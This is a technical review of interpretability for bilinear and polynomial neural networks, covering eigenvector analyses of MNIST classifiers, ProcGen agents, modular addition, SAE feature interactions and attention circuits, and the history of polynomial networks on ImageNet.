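Nearly equal eigenvalues can make eigenvectors unstable, so retraining a model may give different ones. Pearce and colleagues trained five models at each of several sizes and compared eigenvectors of the same rank by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The top eigenvectors had similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and similarity was generally higher for larger models.

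The workshop paper instead searched each new model for the best match to a given eigenvector. Similarity was about 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors between models of width 300, and 0.5 to 0.6 between a model of width 300 and one of width 30. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so even the lower figures are far above chance. Some of the agreement may come from the data, though, since all the digits are in the middle of the frame.

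Classifying digits requires few eigenvectors. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept ten per digit, out of 300, and lost less than 1% in accuracy. Pearce and colleagues report a drop of only 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors, which would be one of MNIST's 10,000 test images. The axis on their plot of accuracy drops is labeled only down to 0.1%, so the 0.01% figure is hard to check. High accuracy also doesn't show that an approximation is close, because it can get every score wrong and still rank the right digit first.

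This structure may not require a strictly bilinear layer. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a gated layer with a modified quadratic activation and reports that the layer keeps the useful weight structure while matching SwiGLU's performance.

The workshop paper also decomposed an MNIST model with two bilinear layers. Each eigenvector of the second layer serves as an output direction for the first, which then has eigenvectors of its own. Each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the first-layer eigenvectors behind the positive eigenvalue included sharp strokes specific to a 6, while those behind the negative one included vague shapes resembling a 6. The authors suggest that an image that only loosely resembles a 6 activates the vague shapes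 more than the sharp strokes, which lowers its score. This is plausible, but they did not test it. At a width of 300, each digit already has 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors, so inspecting them by eye does not scale to deep models.

### Input noise and weight decay

How readable the eigenvectors are depends heavily on training. Without regularization, the top eigenvectors concentrate on a few outlying pixels that are rarely lit, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removes these spots and makes the eigenvectors look more like digits. In Pearce and colleagues' experiment, test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% with moderate noise, and 97.2% with the strongest noise, which had about three times the norm of an average digit.

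Other techniques worked less well. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not prevent the overfitting even at rates above 0.5. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images made the eigenvectors smoother or broader but did not remove the patches near the edges. Large shifts also split one pattern into several eigenvectors, each detecting it in a different place.

The paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvalues. The main text says that more noise lowers the rank, but the appendix measures the opposite. It uses the quantity

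(Σᵢ|λᵢ|)² / Σᵢλᵢ²,

which equals k when k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. Input noise increased this number, while weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, reduced it, as the theory of quadratic networks would suggest. The measurement deserves more trust than the summary. Noise thus makes each eigenvector easier to interpret but leaves more of them to examine, and weight decay removes many of the small ones.

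### A classifier with a hidden target

A task with a known answer is a better test than looking at digits. In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged researchers to work out the rule behind the labels of a small convolutional network that sorted MNIST images into two classes. An image belonged to the "true" class if it resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with light and dark swapped.

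Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges EIS VII*, solved it for the original network. They plotted the activations of a layer of 200 neurons, generated images that strongly activated each neuron, and compared the results with a clue image that Casper had provided. After some trial and error, they arrived at a rule that agreed with 96.2% of the network's labels, and Casper confirmed the solution. Their rule computes the sum

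s = Σᵢ xᵢ(tᵢ − 0.5),

where x is the input image and t is the target, and assigns the "false" class when s falls within a certain band.

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two scores. The largest eigenvalue was 0.19, and the next largest in magnitude were −0.04, −0.02 and 0.02. The eigenvector for 0.19 showed the target and was enough to do the task by itself. Its positive region matches the target and its negative region matches the target's negative, and squaring makes both count as evidence for "true". The other eigenvectors seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data, and they disappeared with stronger regularization.

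This task needed biases because of the threshold. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule amounts to checking whether (s − m)² exceeds a constant, where m is the middle of the band, and biases supply both the shift by m and the constant. Without biases, the difference between the scores is xᵀQx, whose sign stays the same when the image is multiplied by any nonzero number. The model then can't compare s with a fixed threshold, so it has to separate the training images with some other quadratic function of the pixels. Pearce and colleagues found that such solutions generalized poorly.

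This is the most convincing of the image results, because it is easy to see whether the eigenvector shows the target. But the task suits the method unusually well, since the rule is essentially one squared projection. Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer beforehand, and they had to train a new network because their method does not apply to Casper's original one.

### Adversarial masks

If the eigenvectors describe what the classifier uses, they should help in building inputs that fool it. Pearce and colleagues used the weights alone to build masks, which are fixed patterns that can be added to any image. Each mask activates one of ten leading eigenvectors but not the other nine. For the digit 3, masks built from the top three eigenvectors lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the model more often mistook other digits for a 3. The masks worked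 even on a model trained with noise. For a model trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues also built masks confined to pixels near the edge that are lit in fewer than 1% of images. These masks exploited overfitting that the eigenvectors had revealed.

The masks show that the eigenvectors have a causal effect and can be used to predict a weakness without running the model. Some effect is expected, because the eigenvectors are an exact rewriting of the layer, so changing an image's projection onto one must change that eigenvector's contribution. But the algebra does not guarantee that a few directions are enough to change the final decision. The masks do not look like a 3, even when the eigenvectors they come from do, so a pattern's effect on the model does not depend on whether people would recognize it.

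### Bilinear agents in ProcGen

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) extended the method to agents that learn to play video games from rewards. They took a simplified version of IMPALA, a convolutional network, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones. A bilinear convolution slides two filters over the image and multiplies their outputs. Each output is again a quadratic function, but of a small patch, so the same derivation gives an interaction matrix, whose eigenvectors are called "eigenfilters".

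The bilinear agent matched, and sometimes beat, the ReLU agent on the easy setting of four ProcGen games (Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball), which have randomly generated levels. Both networks were simplified, so the comparison is weak evidence of how bilinear layers would perform in a stronger agent.

The analysis focused on Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese. Oozeer and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position and 2,000 without cheese there. These simple classifiers read a property from a network's activations, in this case whether there was cheese at that position. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of nearly 100%. But the probe on the first convolution already reached 99.88%, so the information is easy to get from the image, and a successful probe doesn't show that the agent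 uses it.

They therefore used the probe's weights to choose an output direction for the preceding bilinear layer. An SVD separated the probe's channels from its spatial positions. The strongest component explained only 30% of the variance, and it took 16 components to reach 90%. For the strongest component, the top positive eigenfilter responded most at the cheese but also to other patterns in the maze. The top negative eigenfilter subtracted much of the response to those other patterns without removing the response to the cheese. Together they make a usable cheese detector, though this explains only one component of one probe.

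In ablations, which remove parts of the network to see what breaks, keeping two eigenfilters per output channel fully restored the agent's performance. This was guaranteed, because each channel is a product of two filters and so has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping only one is more informative, and the agent still solved the mazes but took more steps. More interestingly, one eigenvector per action was enough for nearly 100% success on the 20 test mazes, even though the interaction matrices for the actions had many sizable eigenvalues.

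Oozeer and colleagues found it hard to interpret the eigenfilters without data, and the images that most activated the filters were often uninformative. There seems to have been little further work on bilinear agents. Oozeer collaborated on the early stages of a later study of a maze-solving agent, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, whose main finding came from average activations.

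### Modular addition in closed form

Modular addition is one task for which researchers can write down weights that solve it and compare them with the weights found by training. The task is to compute the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a network of the form D(Lx)², which is a bilinear layer with R equal to L. The input x has p positions for a and p for b, with a 1 in each set to mark the number's value, so every hidden unit adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the sum. The network has one output for each possible answer c.

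In Gromov's solution, the weights are cosine waves. Let ω = 2πk/p, where the whole number k sets the unit's frequency, and let φ and ψ be the phases of its two waves. The unit then computes

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ))² = 1 + ½cos(2ωa + 2φ) + ½cos(2ωb + 2ψ) + cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ − ψ).

Squaring has produced a wave in a + b. Adding p to a + b shifts this wave by k whole cycles, so its value depends only on the remainder of a + b after division by p. The unit's weight on output c is cos(ωc + φ + ψ). Multiplying this by the wave in a + b gives ½cos(ω(a + b − c)), which contains no phases, plus another wave that still does. If the phases are random and there are many units, all the waves that still contain a phase roughly cancel, leaving the sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. For p = 97 and k from 1 to 48, this sum is 48 when c is the right answer and −0.5 for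 every other c.

Gradient descent finds nearly the same solution. Gromov's trained networks had periodic weights, and the phases on the output weights were close to φ + ψ. Training also coordinated the phases across units, so trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer units than random phases require. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that helps explain this solution. If a sufficiently wide network of this kind maximizes its margin, roughly the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, every unit must have cosine weights with an output phase of φ + ψ, and the network must use every frequency.

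The formula also covers tasks such as a² + b², and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of many terms. Gromov's networks could learn multiplication too, but he had no formula for their weights. On a³ + ab² + b, the networks never got above 1% accuracy on new examples.

A bilinear layer with separate L and R does not need random phases, because

cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) = cos(ω(a + b)),

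and a similar identity gives the sine. Four products per frequency are enough, or 192 for p = 97.

Gromov understood the network from the waves in its weight matrices, without using eigenvectors. Eigendecomposing the interaction matrix of a single output would have been little help. In an ideal layer that multiplies inputs for a by inputs for b and outputs 1 for the right c and 0 otherwise, the interaction matrix for each c has 97 eigenvalues of 0.5 and 97 of −0.5. These all have the same magnitude, so no eigenvector stands out, and because the eigenvalues repeat, the eigenvectors aren't unique. They can be chosen as cosine waves, which suggest Gromov's algorithm, or as vectors that each contain a single pair of numbers adding up to c, which suggest a lookup table. The difference appears only across all 97 outputs together, where the lookup table needs 9,409 products, one for every pair of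 inputs, and the waves need 192.

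## Interactions between learned features in language models

In the middle layers of language models, output directions have to come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For these layers, Pearce and colleagues rewrote the bilinear tensor so that its entries describe how a layer's input features combine into its output features.

### The bilinear tensor in a feature basis

The method needs two dictionaries, one for the layer's input and one for its output. An SAE has two directions for each feature: the encoder direction measures how active the feature is, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Let f and g be the decoder directions of input features b and c, and let e be the encoder direction of output feature a. With B in its symmetric form, the weight with which b and c together drive a is

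w(a, b, c) = Σᵢⱼₖ eᵢ Bᵢⱼₖ fⱼ gₖ = fᵀQg,

where Q is the interaction matrix for the direction e. It also follows directly from the layer's weights:

w(a, b, c) = ½ Σₕ (Dᵀe)ₕ [(Lf)ₕ(Rg)ₕ + (Lg)ₕ(Rf)ₕ],

where h runs over the hidden units. Write z(b) for the activation of feature b. The drive toward output feature a is then the sum of w(a, b, c) z(b) z(c) over all b and c. Each pair of different features appears twice in this sum, so a weight of 0.2 and activations of 3 and 2 contribute 2.4. If either feature is absent, the pair contributes nothing. A feature can also interact with itself, which adds w(a, b, b) z(b)².

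The sum would be exact if the input were exactly the sum of its features, but an SAE always leaves some error. Writing the input as x̂ + r, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and r is the error, gives

xᵀQx = x̂ᵀQx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQr + rᵀQr.

Only the first term is a sum over feature pairs. In a linear layer, the error r would add one separate term, but in a bilinear layer it also multiplies every active feature. The error need not be small. If r accounts for 15% of the input's squared length and is at right angles to x̂, it is 42% as long as x̂.

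The output SAE also has a threshold. Pearce and colleagues write the output activation as the ReLU of the sum, which would make feature a active whenever its drive is positive. However, the SAEs they trained use TopK, which keeps the 30 largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. Whether feature a is active therefore depends on how strongly the input drives all the other output features, not only on the weights w(a, b, c) for a. Those weights do determine the feature's value when it is among the 30 largest, apart from the SAE error.

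The third difficulty is the number of pairs. The smallest language model in the study has a width of 512 and dictionaries of 2,048 features. Counting self-interactions, each output feature has 2,098,176 pair weights, so the layer has about 4.3 billion pair weights, compared with 3.1 million parameters in L, R and D. Far fewer pairs are active on any one input, since 30 active input features form only 465 pairs.

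### The negation circuit

The most detailed example is a circuit in a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs and about 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues trained the model on a cleaned version of TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They say they cherry-picked the circuit, so it shows what the method can find but may not be typical.

The circuit computes two output features in layer 4. Both activate on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One, which Pearce and colleagues call the not-good feature, makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next. The other, the not-bad feature, does the same for negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are nearly opposite. The two features may well be a single quantity that the SAE splits in two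 because its activations cannot be negative.

The strongest interactions for the not-good feature pair a negation feature with a feature that promotes negative words. If a story has led the model to expect "bad", then "good" is the better guess after "not", and the circuit makes this switch. Neither kind of input feature interacts much with itself, so both have to be present, as in an AND gate. The one positive-sentiment feature among the top interactions has the opposite sign, so together with a negation it lowers the not-good feature. These interactions are all far larger than the standard deviation across pairs of different features, which is 0.004.

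The interaction matrix for the not-good feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that x₁x₂ has. Combining their eigenvectors into a product of two linear functions gives two directions with a cosine of

(0.62 − 0.66)/(0.62 + 0.66) ≈ −0.03,

so they are almost perpendicular. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. When a negation feature joins it, the positive eigenvector dominates. (The paper's account of this step calls the sentiment features positive, having called the same group negative a paragraph earlier. The interactions make sense only if they are negative.)

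Two directions that do not come from the SAEs support this interpretation. Pearce and colleagues projected both onto the two eigenvectors. The difference between the unembedding vectors of "bad" and "good" aligned with the sentiment features, and the layer's input for a text that starts with "not" aligned with the negation features.

The value computed from the two eigenvectors alone correlates with the not-good feature's activation at 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 over inputs where the feature is active. The higher figure corresponds to about 58% of the variance, so even in a hand-picked case much of the variation comes from the other 510 eigenvectors. The algebra guarantees the circuit's effect on the layer's output but not on the model's next-word predictions, and Pearce and colleagues did not edit the circuit to test whether those predictions changed as the explanation implies.

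### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

Pearce and colleagues ran a broader test on the TinyStories model and on two models, with 162 and 335 million parameters, that they trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text. At about two thirds of each model's depth, they approximated each output feature's activation using only the top eigenvectors of its interaction matrix, then correlated the approximation with the actual activation. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two.

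This test avoids some of the problems above because it uses the layer's real input, so it needs no input dictionary and has no input error. However, it counts only inputs on which the feature is active, so an approximation could produce large values on many inputs where the feature is off and still score well. Pearce and colleagues explain that correlations on inactive inputs are generally lower because noise dominates there, but predicting when a feature will fire requires those inputs too. A high correlation also doesn't mean that anyone can say what the eigenvectors represent, because using all the eigenvectors would give a perfect correlation for every feature, interpretable or not.

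The result also depends heavily on how long the SAE was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of layer 12 in the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured the correlation with two eigenvectors.

| Training steps (relative) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of model loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
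| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

With longer training, the mean correlation more than tripled, while the usual measures of SAE quality barely changed. In the SAEs with little training, features fell into a low-correlation group and a high-correlation group, and longer training moved features into the higher group. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a hidden transition near convergence. The mean was still rising at the last doubling of training, so it is unknown where it would level off.

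The layer was the same throughout, so whether an interaction matrix has low rank depends on the output direction. Encouragingly, training an SAE on activations alone moves it toward directions that the layer computes in a simple way. Directions from a barely trained SAE mostly lack low rank, perhaps because an undertrained encoder direction is a good direction plus noise. Since the interaction matrix Q is linear in the output direction, the noise would add its own interaction matrix with many moderate eigenvalues.

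Less encouragingly, whether a feature has low rank depends on the dictionary as well as the layer. Someone who analyzed the first SAE would have concluded that the layer's computations were complicated, and the reconstruction error would not have shown that this conclusion depended on the choice of SAE.

### Feature pairs in attention scores

Ordinary transformers already contain a bilinear operation. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If x is the residual stream at the query position and y is the residual stream at the key position, the score is xᵀMy, where M is the product of the head's query and key matrices (up to a constant). When both streams are written as weighted sums of feature directions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, and the coefficient for the pair with directions f and g is fᵀMg.

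In an attention head, unlike in an MLP, x and y are different vectors, so the antisymmetric part of M matters. For example, a head may attend from verbs to nouns without attending from nouns to verbs.

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning*, looked for the pairs of query and key features that matter in three layers of GPT-2 small. They trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys to reproduce the attention pattern. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct everything in the queries and keys, including differences between low scores that softmax pushes to zero. Each of their dictionaries had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active at a time. In an earlier, less careful attempt, dictionaries trained for ordinary reconstruction needed about 16,000 features to produce attention patterns of similar quality.

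With 12 attention heads, two dictionaries of this size give about 69 million weights. Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask to remove as many of these weights as possible while preserving the attention pattern. The mask removed over 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer. The model predicted text almost as well with the reconstructed patterns as with the real ones.

That percentage makes the interactions look sparser than they are. Between 80% and 95% of the features in each dictionary were dead (they never activated), so between 96% and 99.75% of the weights involved a dead feature and could be removed without effect. Among live features, the mask kept somewhere between 1% and 30% of the weights, which is still a large reduction.

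Some of the surviving pairs matched earlier findings. In two heads that other researchers had linked to names, the most active pair had a key feature that fired on names. A second query feature, which fired on titles, also attended to names, so several query features can produce the same behavior in one head. One randomly sampled pair linked months to numbers that could be the day of the month. Wynroe and Sharkey add that many features and pairs remained extremely hard to interpret.

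Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later applied the same expansion to a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They kept the bias and SAE error as explicit terms, so that the parts add up to the real attention score. When they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, they found that "yellow" features on one side and "banana" features on the other raised the score in some heads and lowered it in others. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. This evidence is stronger than that for the negation circuit because it includes an intervention on the model's behavior. The expansion explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern, where softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues also still had to look for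 inhibitory effects by hand.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed scores for all pairs of SAE features from the weights of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, without choosing a prompt. They flagged features that, as queries, should send nearly all their attention to a few keys. Removing a flagged feature changed the head's attention more than removing a comparable feature did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. So the weights alone are enough to identify features that steer attention. However, they tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most, so it is unclear how much these features matter on ordinary text. They also had to approximate normalization one feature at a time, although in the running model it depends on the whole residual stream.

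### Large weights that have no use

The pair weights are not independent of each other. In the TinyStories model, each output feature has about 2.1 million pair weights, all determined by the 131,328 coefficients of one symmetric 512 × 512 matrix, so most of the weights can be calculated from the others.

Suppose a layer multiplies a sentiment direction by a negation direction with weight 1. A feature for kitchen utensils whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with sentiment then has a weight of 0.3 with negation, whether or not this helps the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. These weights appear even when the dictionary is perfect, because there are more features than dimensions. In the toy models Olah and colleagues built to resemble real ones, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in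 size, so a size cutoff could not separate them.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same in a trained one-layer transformer with an ordinary ReLU MLP, described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection could only do harm. When they removed weights in order of their measured effect on the output, removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse. Measuring the effects took about 537 million tokens of text.

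The model's attention scores, its only bilinear part, followed the same pattern. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on a bilinear MLP, but the cause is the same there: too many features in too few dimensions. The top interactions of the not-good feature make sense together, which is evidence against interference in that case, but assuming the same for a feature that nobody picked by hand would be risky.

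Other methods for reading weights therefore add a check against data. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) studies transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers. It treats a connection as meaningful only if it is an outlier, then runs the model to confirm that the suggested token activates the feature. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar et al., 2025) compares ranking feature pairs in GPT-2 small by weights with ranking them by gradients from a small amount of text. The gradient ranking found more of the cases in which a feature was active and used fewer pairs, but it produced more false positives.

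### How far the method is weight-based

The language-model results are not weight-based in the strict sense, because they depend on SAEs trained on about 150 million tokens. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. The data affect more than the labels, since the same layer looked complicated or simple depending on how long the SAE had trained.

Methods that don't use SAEs can still depend on human or statistical choices. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) find directions in attention heads by comparing queries and keys that match in some property with ones that don't. A person has to choose the property, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may not be the unit the model uses. The higher-order SVD needs neither data nor a chosen property, but it ranks components by size, which is a poor guide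 to how much the model uses them.

The weights provide the link between the input and output features. Once e, f and g are fixed, w(a, b, c) is an exact property of the layer and holds on every input, which is an advantage over gradient-based estimates. *PolySAE* (2026) instead learns interactions from activations, by adding products of features to an SAE's decoder. Those products describe patterns in the activations rather than what any layer computes.

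The advantage shrinks on unfamiliar inputs, where it would be most valuable. The coefficients remain correct, but the dictionary may describe the input badly, in which case the error terms dominate. If the output SAE has no feature for refusing a harmful request, no list of pair weights will explain a refusal. The eigenvectors are less affected by a poor dictionary because they apply to the actual input and need an SAE only for the output direction.

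The eigenvalues also bound the error from dropping eigenvectors, using no data beyond the feature's direction. If an analyst drops all eigenvectors with eigenvalues of magnitude at most μ, the error is at most μ|x|² for any input x. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could support safety claims, but at present they would be loose. For example, the not-good feature's top eigenvalue is 0.62. With a hypothetical μ of 0.1, the bound is 0.1|x|², while the top eigenvector's average activation for an input in a random direction is only 0.62|x|²/512, or about 0.001|x|².

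## Polynomial networks from sigma-pi units to Π-nets

The bilinear layer belongs to a larger family of networks that multiply inputs together. Researchers have built such networks since the late 1960s, mostly for reasons unrelated to interpreting weights. Their work shows which polynomials a network of practical size can represent and how well these networks recognize images.

### Exact polynomials and approximate ones

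Each output of a polynomial network is a polynomial in the inputs. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition in which linear maps with biases alternate with a function that raises every hidden value to a fixed power. With one hidden layer and a power of 2, this gives D(Lx)², the kind of bilinear layer that Gromov trained on modular addition. The outputs are also polynomials in the weights, as *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so mathematicians can study these networks with algebraic geometry.

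A ReLU network is not a polynomial network, although a large enough one can approximate any polynomial on a bounded region. Its output is piecewise linear, so no single list of coefficients describes all of it. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) notes that adding ReLUs to a polynomial network makes its output piecewise polynomial. Many published "polynomial networks" are hybrids of this kind. Networks that divide by a quantity computed from the input, as most normalization layers do, are not polynomial either.

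### Ways to avoid storing every coefficient

The number of coefficients grows roughly as dᴺ for d inputs and degree N. With 768 inputs, each output has 295,296 quadratic coefficients, about 75.8 million of degree 3, and about 14.6 billion of degree 4. Every practical design therefore omits most of these coefficients or computes them from a smaller set of parameters.

Alexey Ivakhnenko's group method of data handling, from the late 1960s, builds a polynomial from small units, each of which fits a quadratic function of two inputs, with six coefficients. The units with the lowest error on held-out data supply the inputs to the next layer, so the polynomial's degree can double with each layer. *Π-nets* (Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues, 2020) mentions that the method is often called the first deep neural network, but argues that units with so few inputs cannot handle high-dimensional data.

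David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland described sigma-pi units in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Such a unit computes

Σⱼ wⱼ Πᵢ xᵢ,

where the product for each j runs over its own chosen set of inputs. For example, a unit with the sets {1, 2} and {3} computes w₁x₁x₂ + w₂x₃. Here x₁ acts as a gate for x₂. The formula does not factorize anything. It saves weights only if someone decides in advance which products to include.

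Higher-order networks of the same period included all products up to some degree and used symmetry to reduce the number of weights. In 1987 Lee Giles and Tom Maxwell showed that symmetry could also build in invariances. For example, if 768 pixels form a ring and the weight for each pair depends only on the distance between the two, the unit's output stays the same when the pattern shifts around the ring. The unit then has 385 distinct quadratic weights instead of 295,296.

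Yoan Shin and Joydeep Ghosh reversed the order of the operations in their pi-sigma network of 1991. It first forms several weighted sums of all the inputs and then multiplies them:

y = σ(Πⱼ (wⱼᵀx + bⱼ)),

where σ is an optional final nonlinearity. Without σ and with two sums, this is one hidden unit of a bilinear layer with biases. A cubic unit on 768 inputs needs only 2,307 numbers, but a single product is very restrictive. For example, x₁² + x₂² is zero only where both inputs are zero, whereas a product of two linear functions is zero along whole lines. Later designs therefore added up several such products.

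A sum of products of linear functions corresponds to a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of outer products, each with one vector per index. The tensor's CP rank is the smallest number of terms needed. A bilinear layer is a CP decomposition of its tensor B, with one term for each hidden unit.

Steffen Rendle's factorization machine (2010) applies a similar idea to recommendation data, where most pairs of inputs never occur together. Each input i gets a short vector vᵢ, and the model computes

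w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢᵀvⱼ)xᵢxⱼ.

If each of 768 inputs has a vector of length 10, then 7,680 numbers determine all 294,528 pair weights. The model can also estimate the weight of a pair that never appears in the training data, because it learns vᵢ and vⱼ from other pairs. Apart from its diagonal, the interaction matrix has low rank by design, whereas Pearce and colleagues found low rank in bilinear classifiers after training.

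### The Π-net recursion

Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues extended factorization to any degree by sharing factors between degrees. Their simplest Π-net starts from h₁ = U₁x and repeats

hₙ = (Uₙx) ⊙ hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₁

for n from 2 to N, where each Uₙ is a weight matrix. A matrix D and a bias turn the last hidden vector into the output. Writing a, b and c for U₁x, U₂x and U₃x, the first steps are

h₂ = a + a ⊙ b,

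h₃ = h₂ + c ⊙ h₂ = a + a ⊙ b + a ⊙ c + a ⊙ b ⊙ c.

The result contains terms of degree 1, 2 and 3, all built from three matrices. It factors into a ⊙ (1 + b) ⊙ (1 + c), so each hidden unit is a pi-sigma unit with two biases equal to 1. Stopping at h₂ gives a bilinear layer with a bias of 1 in one factor.

Sharing restricts the polynomial, because every term contains a. A unit with a = x₁, b = x₂ and c = x₃ computes x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, so a separate x₂x₃ term must come from another hidden unit. But sharing also reduces the number of input matrices. For degree 10, it takes 10 matrices, compared with 55 when each degree is factorized separately (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Hadamard product in deep learning*).

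Another version of the recursion is hₙ = (Aₙx) ⊙ (Sₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ). The extra matrix Sₙ mixes the hidden units between steps, so a unit is no longer just a product of linear functions. StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019, already fed a transformed version of its input into every layer in this way. "Π-nets: Deep Polynomial Neural Networks" attributes StyleGAN's improvement over its predecessor to the rising degree of the polynomial.

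Within one recursion, each step multiplies the previous result by a linear function of the original input, which raises the degree by 1. Feeding the output of one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees. Eight multiplications therefore give degree 9 in a single recursion, but degree 2⁸ = 256 in a chain of eight quadratic blocks. The Π-nets for image recognition are chains of this kind. A few million weights determine all of their coefficients, so a high degree does not mean that the coefficients can be set independently.

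### Results on image recognition

The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, reaches 69.8% accuracy, but only 20.5% without its ReLUs. A Π-net made by turning each of its blocks into a quadratic polynomial reached 65.3%. In the original experiments on smaller image sets, accuracy fell as the degree of each block rose from 2 to 5, a drop tentatively attributed to overfitting. The best results in those experiments came from hybrids that kept the activation functions.

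Chrysos, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition*, addressed the overfitting with normalization and standard regularization methods. Their R-PolyNets reached 70.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On STL-10, a smaller dataset, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 82.8%, compared with 74.1% for ResNet18, though the ResNet18 baseline did not have the same regularization. R-PolyNets are not strictly polynomial, because they use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a region, and a normalization that divides by each image's own statistics.

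*Multilinear Operator Networks* (Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024) then introduced MONet. Its basic layer computes D[(Lx) ⊙ (Rx) + Lx], where R is a product of two thinner matrices. Two layers make a block of degree 4, and the networks have more than ten blocks, so the nominal degree exceeds four million. The larger ImageNet model reached 81.3% accuracy, about the same as a small vision transformer. Part of the gain over R-PolyNets probably comes from a larger network and much longer training.

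| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2015 | 11.7 | 69.8% |
| ResNet18 without ReLU | – | 11.7 | 20.5% |
| Π-net | 2020 | 12.4 | 65.3% |
| R-PolyNet | 2023 | 12.4 | 70.2% |
| MONet-S | 2024 | 32.9 | 81.3% |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 2026 | 26 | 83.9% |
| CPolyNeXt-S, additions and multiplications only | 2026 | 26 | 82.7% |
| APolyNeXt-L | 2026 | 57 | 85.2% |

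By 2026, polynomial networks had closed the gap with comparable conventional networks. In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026) replaced the activation functions in an existing family of vision models with products. Their convolutional models (CPolyNeXt) beat conventional counterparts of similar size, with the small model reaching 83.9% accuracy against 83.0%. Their largest model with attention (APolyNeXt-L) matched its counterpart at 85.2%.

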